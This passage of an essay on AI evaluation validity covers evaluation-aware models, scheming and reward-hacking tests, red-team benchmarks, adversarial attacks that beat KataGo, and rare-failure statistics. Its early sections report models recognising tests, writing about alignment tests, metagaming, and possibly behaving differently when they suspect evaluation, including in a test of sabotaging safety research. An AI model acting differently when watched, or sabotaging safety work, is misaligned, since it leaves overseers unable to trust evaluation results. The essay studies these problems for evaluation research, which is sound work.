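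The scheming tests check for deception and sabotage, and the reward hacking tests check for cheating to get a better score. The detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of conversations as evaluations across all the traditional tests, including two private ones that GPT-5.2 is unlikely to have seen in training. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

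The 5.38% and 5.12% figures are close, as expected, because everything in a simulated conversation except the last reply is real. Their closeness confirms that replacing the reply doesn't reveal that the conversation is simulated. The real conversations that the detector misclassified were often from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. If the task would also look like a test in real use, the model will be suspicious in both settings, and the evaluation still represents deployment. Suspicion caused by something in the test environment, such as an oddly empty folder, is a bigger problem because it won't arise in deployment. The bank should therefore keep genuine messages that look like tests, such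 as "prove you can add up", in its test set.

### How recognition can distort results

A model that recognises a test could behave better or worse than usual. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which used simulated environments to study an Anthropic model's part in a security incident, describes both possibilities. A model may attack computers more readily if it thinks they are fake, which would make the test overstate the danger. It may also hold back because it realises that somebody is testing its alignment, and the test would then understate the danger. The models often considered whether the services were simulated, but all except GPT-6 Astra said that the services were real more often than they said the services were simulated.

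A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't prove that it changed its behaviour. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every AIME conversation as an evaluation, but a mathematics problem has the same answer whoever is asking. In one of the scheming tests, based on the prisoner's dilemma, the detector labelled every conversation as an evaluation, yet the model never wrote about an alignment test and engaged in metagaming only 0.33% of the time. The detector was also asked directly whether each conversation was an evaluation, while the model doing the task was not.

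The 26.80% figure for written awareness comes mostly from one test. About 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming conversations came from a test of whether the model would sabotage safety research, and written awareness occurred in 43.68% of them. In the other scheming tests, the rate ranged from 0% to 14%. Alignment tests differ a lot, so an average over them depends on which ones the evaluators ran most.

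Williams and colleagues also had monitors judge how much these thoughts influenced the model's decisions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average influence of metagaming was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real conversations. This suggests that awareness sometimes influences what the model does, and OpenAI has written elsewhere that such awareness has affected the results of some alignment tests. But the monitors read the model's account of its reasoning, which can be incomplete, and nobody observed what the model would have done without the suspicion.

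An experiment would have to change the signs of a test and keep the task the same. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) defines a "safety validity gap" for this purpose,

SVG = |S₁ − S₂|,

where S₁ and S₂ are a model's scores on some measure of safety, such as its refusal rate, in two contexts that mean the same but differ in how much they look like an evaluation. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests that look like a test and 80% of matched requests that look like real use, the gap is 15 points. The study uses harmless requests as a control, where the gap should be close to zero. A paraphrase control would be worth adding, since removing the signs of a test also changes the wording.

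The same study separates a model's behaviour from its internal activity. A model may internally represent the difference between tests and real use without this affecting its answers. Superficial formatting may also change its answers even when it has no general internal representation of being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well evaluation conversations can be distinguished from deployment ones. It contains 413 conversations from evaluations and 333 from deployment, and it collects fresh evaluation conversations from each model instead of reusing another model's. It also separates chats from coding sessions, which is sensible because coding sessions make up 44% of its deployment conversations but only 24% of its evaluation ones. If chats and coding sessions were mixed, a detector could beat chance just by recognising the kind of task.

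### How far red-team benchmarks are from ordinary chat

Evaluators can also compare test prompts with user messages directly, without running a model. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used red-team benchmarks made up of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public set of conversations. She compared both the words in each prompt and embeddings of its meaning.

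Prompts in the same benchmark had an average similarity of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. The average similarity between benchmark prompts and user queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 by words and 0.055 by meaning. Two other measures of the distance between sets of prompts also separated the benchmarks from the user queries.

The comparison does not include a figure for how similar user queries are to one another. People ask chatbots about many different things, so two random user queries may be no more alike than a user query and a benchmark prompt. In that case, the low similarity would mainly reflect the variety of ordinary use and the narrowness of the benchmarks. The other distance measures suit the question better, but they put the two benchmarks about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). This suggests that red-team prompts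 are not a single distribution either.

Prompts written to cause harm unsurprisingly differ from ordinary chat. Kaur measured only the benchmarks' distance from ordinary use, and she cautions that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use but close to what real attackers send, as its designers intend. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. Her results are a reason not to treat a benchmark's failure rate as the rate ordinary users will see, but they don't show that the benchmarks are bad tests of resistance to attack.

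How far a test's inputs are from real use is also an imperfect guide to how misleading the test will be. OpenAI's difficult prompts came from its own users, but tests using them still got the direction of change wrong for violent wrongdoing at all three releases.

### Independent checks and tests of usefulness

The strongest evidence in this area comes from a company testing its own method on its own models. The researchers registered their forecasts publicly and reported results that contradicted them, which makes the study more credible than most company research. But outsiders can't check the real rates, and no independent group appears to have repeated the forecasts on another company's models, which would require that company's logs.

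The study is also about misbehaviour, so it doesn't show that replayed conversations predict how capable or useful a model will be. OpenAI says the method could be applied to any property of a deployed model. The closest evidence on usefulness comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks taken from WildChat conversations. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), WildBench scores correlate strongly (r² = 0.94) with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

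WildBench's agreement with votes on another website is encouraging for comparisons between models, but it doesn't show how often users get a correct answer. Sheahan and Carroll describe benchmarks like WildBench as small sets of difficult prompts, so WildBench is also a selected set of real conversations that seems to rank models well. Choosing tasks because they are hard may distort the rankings less than choosing them because a particular model failed.

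The bank could test the new model's usefulness by replaying a random sample of conversations from its own logs and having call-centre staff grade the new answers. It would need far fewer conversations than OpenAI did, because wrong answers are much more common than the misbehaviour in OpenAI's study. If the new model gets about 4% of queries wrong, 2,000 graded replies would be enough to estimate its error rate on the logged queries to within about one percentage point. Staff would need to grade another sample after the launch to check how accurate the forecast was.

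## Attackers, rare events and changing use

The main objection to a strict in-distribution constraint is that some inputs arrive without warning. For example, conversations replayed from the bank's August logs can't include a fraud that somebody invents in October.

### What an attacker wants and can send

The logs are little help with attackers, so evaluators need another way to decide which attacks to test. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that evaluators should start from a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, what they can send, and whether the defender can respond after seeing an attack.

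Most research on defences at the time used a single rule. The attacker received a random image x with the correct label y, and could add a small change δ to its pixels. The worst such change is

δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the classifier's loss and ε limits the size of the change, often so tightly that people would hardly notice it.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. Researchers often cited an attack that subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows them over.

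Other limits on the attacker did match real cases:

| What the attacker can send | Example |
|---|---|
| A change nobody could detect | No compelling example |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a bystander | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and security guards |
| Anything that delivers a required payload | Spam that still contains its advertisement |
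| Anything at all | A thief's attempts to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Viewers of a pirated match don't mind if the picture is cropped, so a test limited to invisible changes would miss the attacks that pirates actually use. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this problem on a handwritten-digit classifier whose defence nobody had broken with small changes. When they altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit easy for a person to read, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the classifier, typically after about six attempts.

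The same reasoning can justify very strange test inputs. The thief with the stolen phone can show it anything, because nobody is watching. Someone typing into the bank's public chat window can also enter anything, so random tokens are a fair test of the assistant's security. But if the attacker hides instructions in a document that an employee will read before the assistant does, the text has to look ordinary enough for the employee to pass it on.

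An attacker can also submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and wait for the classifier to make a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many of the defences they reviewed made the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and so more vulnerable to this attack.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument and added a section with his own view. He argued that researchers should approximate the conditions of deployment, including how often an attacker is present. Suppose a defence costs the bank's assistant 1 percentage point of accuracy on ordinary queries and gains 19 points on attacks. If attacks make up a share a of all queries, the defence improves overall accuracy when

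19a > 1 × (1 − a),

that is, when attacks exceed 5% of queries. Goodfellow gave a real comparison in which one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defence was never the best choice, although it made the model more robust than having no defence.

This includes attackers in the deployment distribution, but it treats all errors as equally serious and the share of attacks as fixed. A bank would probably accept many unhelpful answers to prevent one theft, and thieves will send more attacks once they find one that works.

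### Go positions that hardly ever arise

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, normally beats the best human players easily. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

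In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network during training but could not see its internal weights, and it made only legal moves. An early version got KataGo to end the game too soon, which a simple patch prevented. A later version got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

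The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer.

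Ordinary games were unlikely to reveal this weakness. KataGo's creator, David Wu, commenting on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack, estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. A representative sample of 1,000 games would therefore contain fewer than one such game on average. People had used KataGo widely since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. But a player can reliably create these positions with a simple strategy, as *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains.

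Wu also suggested a cause. A group of stones survives as long as it has adjacent empty points, called liberties. He thought the network counted liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone, which works along a chain but can count the same points repeatedly around a ring. Because rings are rare, training did little to push the network toward a better method. He was more than 70% confident in the general idea, which relied partly on the type of network KataGo uses. Later experiments found the same weakness in a different type of network, so the network's design is probably not the main cause.

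### Whether KataGo is still superhuman

The defeats show that humans can beat KataGo under normal rules, though it still beats the best humans in ordinary games. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", and Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, said his team now uses the phrase "typically superhuman".

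The adversary arguably had an unfair advantage. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo without limit. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* doubted that beating the chess champion Magnus Carlsen after millions of queries to a perfect simulation of him would count as beating him. I think this objection has some force against the adversary's victories but much less against Pelrine's, because he used a strategy that other people can learn and have since used to beat several Go programs.

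The answer also depends on what opponents know. KataGo would probably keep its reputation in a tournament against players who had never heard of the attack, but it might do much worse once they had all read about it. Old games are a poor guide to how often rings will appear in future ones, because opponents can now aim for them.

### Defences that stopped only the old attack

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after it trained further against the defended program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

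Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving, and built a program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They trained new adversaries against each one:

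| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
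| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The separately trained attacker, for example, almost always lost when the program searched more. *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when search increased from 4,096 to 65,536 visits. But every defended program still lost to some new attack, usually a variation on the ring that a human player could easily have handled. The newest KataGo version tested is from May 2024, so the results don't show whether later versions are safer.

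Evaluators should therefore be cautious about testing a defence only against known attacks. The program from the nine rounds lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to attacks it had trained against, so a test that used only those attacks would have made it look excellent. Gilmer and colleagues suggest keeping some families of alterations out of a defender's training and testing on those. This gives some evidence about unfamiliar attacks, although a real attacker may devise one that falls outside all of the families.

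Gleave told Scientific American that if researchers can't fix the problem in Go, they have little prospect of soon fixing "jailbreaks", prompts that make a chatbot give harmful answers it was trained to withhold. The comparison is reasonable, but the adversaries practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, whereas a company that runs a chatbot can watch for attacks, block accounts and update the model. But a chatbot's attackers also have far more options than a Go player choosing among legal moves, because they can write almost anything.

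### Failures too rare to sample

Rare failures can escape a representative test even when nobody is trying to cause them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a random sample of 1 million conversations contains no such answer is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%.

If the service handles 50 million conversations a day, the model will still give about five dangerous answers daily.

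A clean sample does set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

One million clean conversations show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate in this example. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, evaluators would need about 30 million clean conversations and a grader that catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/n for n clean conversations.

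Evaluators can find many more rare failures if they know which kinds of query to test. Suppose that 0.1% of the bank's queries report suspected fraud, and that the assistant mishandles 5% of them. Only 1 in 20,000 queries would then produce such a failure, so a random sample of 2,000 queries has about a 10% chance of containing one or more. If the evaluators instead test 1,000 fraud reports and 1,000 other queries, they should see about 50 failures on the fraud reports.

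To get the overall failure rate, the evaluators weight each group's failure rate by its share of real traffic, as with the garbled queries. Statisticians call this method stratified sampling. The fraud reports contribute 0.001 × 5%, or 5 failures per 100,000 queries. To estimate this contribution as precisely without stratifying, the evaluators would need a random sample of about a million queries.

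The method needs realistic fraud reports and a good estimate of how common they are. If they could make up anywhere from 0.05% to 0.2% of queries, they could account for 2.5 to 10 failures per 100,000 queries. But the bank can learn that the assistant mishandles one fraud report in 20 without knowing how common the reports are, and that failure rate may be enough reason to delay the assistant's release.

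Oversampling also does little to find dangers that nobody thought of. If the 1,000 other queries produce no failures, the upper limit on that group's failure rate is still about 3 in 1,000. A search for failures, like the one that beat KataGo, can sometimes reveal a new danger. The bank could then use its logs to estimate how often the conditions for that danger arise without an attacker.

### Hazards inserted into real driving scenes

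Few recordings of ordinary driving include a fire in the road. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested driving models on rare hazards by using an image generator to add them to 66 real scenes from driving in Germany. The models take in camera images, output text describing what the car should do and then predict its path. The added hazards included a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane and a falling cyclist. Each had to be a plausible continuation of the previous two seconds and serious enough to require a different response.

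Another model, Gemini, judged whether the explanation and the path responded properly to the hazard. The last column shows how often both did and the explanation matched the path:

| Driving model | Explanation responded | Path responded | Both, and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accurate paths and consistent explanations | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
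| Trained to match expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, an existing open model | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

On the ordinary German scenes, the model trained for accurate paths predicted paths slightly better than the one also trained for consistent explanations, but its paths responded to the inserted hazards less often. A test of ordinary driving alone would therefore have favoured the model that seemed worse in emergencies. But the difference was 16 responses against 21, with only 66 scenes, and could easily be chance. The study also reports a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo on the strictest measure, but this comes from about five successes against three.

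The low scores are worrying, but they don't show how often these models would crash, because the models only predicted a path for each scene and didn't drive. None of them were trained on AI-generated images either, so some may have been affected by the unfamiliar look of the edited pictures, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results only as a directional signal. Inserting a harmless object, such as a parked bicycle, with the same tool would help separate the effect of editing from the effect of the hazard.

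The scenes are plausible but deliberately unrepresentative, since every one contains an emergency. They are suitable for testing whether a car responds to a fire in the road. To estimate how many accidents the car would have, evaluators would also need to know how often such hazards occur.

### Natural changes and artificial ones

Deployment can also change without an attack or emergency, for example when customers start photographing documents with different phones. Evaluators often use artificial changes in place of changes they can't yet observe. For image classifiers, the artificial changes include noise, blur and simulated fog.

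Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this substitute in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They ran 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions, which included both artificial changes and natural variation, such as newly collected photographs and neighbouring frames of a video. A classifier that is more accurate on standard photographs usually does better on new ones too, so they measured what they called effective robustness:

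effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the standard test.

Suppose that classifiers scoring 75% on the standard test usually score 63% on new photographs. A classifier that scores 75% on the standard test and 66% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Taori and colleagues found that image classifiers' robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural changes. Most techniques for making classifiers robust gave no extra protection against the natural changes tested. Training on larger and more varied collections of images sometimes helped, but it didn't eliminate the drop in accuracy those changes caused.

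Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) qualified this conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They found that training on artificially altered images could improve accuracy under some natural changes, especially in texture and in fine detail such as blur, but not under others, such as a change in the part of the world where the photographs were taken. The artificial alteration probably has to resemble the natural change.

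Later work on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, supported Taori and colleagues' finding about training data. CLIP was much more robust to natural variation than earlier classifiers. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared possible reasons in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* and concluded that the main reason was the variety of its training images.

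These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Accuracy on noisy images often predicted accuracy on new photographs poorly, which is a reason to prefer realistic tests. But the classifiers also lost accuracy on ordinary new photographs, and a test set drawn only from the original source would not have revealed this loss.

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, in *LANCE* (2023), tried to produce changes that are both new and realistic. Their program writes a caption for a photograph, changes one detail in the caption and edits the picture to match. The detail can be the subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the style of the image, but the correct label has to stay the same. In one example, a classifier labeled a picture a howler monkey with 98% confidence. After the program changed the leaves from green to orange, the classifier labeled the animal a gorilla with 75% confidence.

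Prabhu and colleagues report significant and consistent drops in accuracy on such pictures across a range of classifiers. Some of the loss could come from unintended changes, like the empty plates Vendrow and colleagues found in generated pictures. Someone also has to decide which kinds of detail to vary. The method can help evaluators prepare for orange leaves, but it can't predict what people will photograph next year.

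The bank could use its own history to estimate how much the assistant's error rate rises as queries change. It could test the assistant on queries from the month after its last update, then on queries from each later month. If the error rate rises from 4% to 6% over half a year, a rate measured in August will probably be too low by February. The estimate will be less useful if the bank launches a product unlike anything it has sold before.

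### Let the claim decide the inputs

These cases support the rule that a test's acceptable inputs depend on the claim being tested. The rule applies to ordinary use, attacks and emergencies, so evaluators can fill a test with fires and falling cyclists as long as they don't report the result as an everyday failure rate.

The rule doesn't specify who chooses the claim. A company could avoid a difficult test by claiming only that its product works well on average, while customers assume that it is also secure. Calling Go programs "superhuman" caused this kind of confusion. A buyer or regulator may therefore need to insist on a broader claim than the developer would choose.

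Gilmer and Goodfellow also disagreed about how to judge a model once the inputs are fixed. Gilmer and colleagues expected a classifier to be easier to attack if it makes mistakes on more of the inputs available to an attacker. Goodfellow replied that the number of mistakes usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. KataGo's defeats support Goodfellow's view, because the positions that led to them were very rare in ordinary play but easy for an opponent to create.

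It is also unclear how strictly evaluators should exclude inputs that a claim doesn't cover. Chat models ranked almost the same on Petri's artificial scenarios as in ordinary conversations, but classifiers' performance on noisy or blurred images often didn't predict their performance on new photographs. An artificial test can be a useful substitute if somebody has checked it against results from real use, but no such results exist for attacks that haven't been invented or products that haven't been launched.
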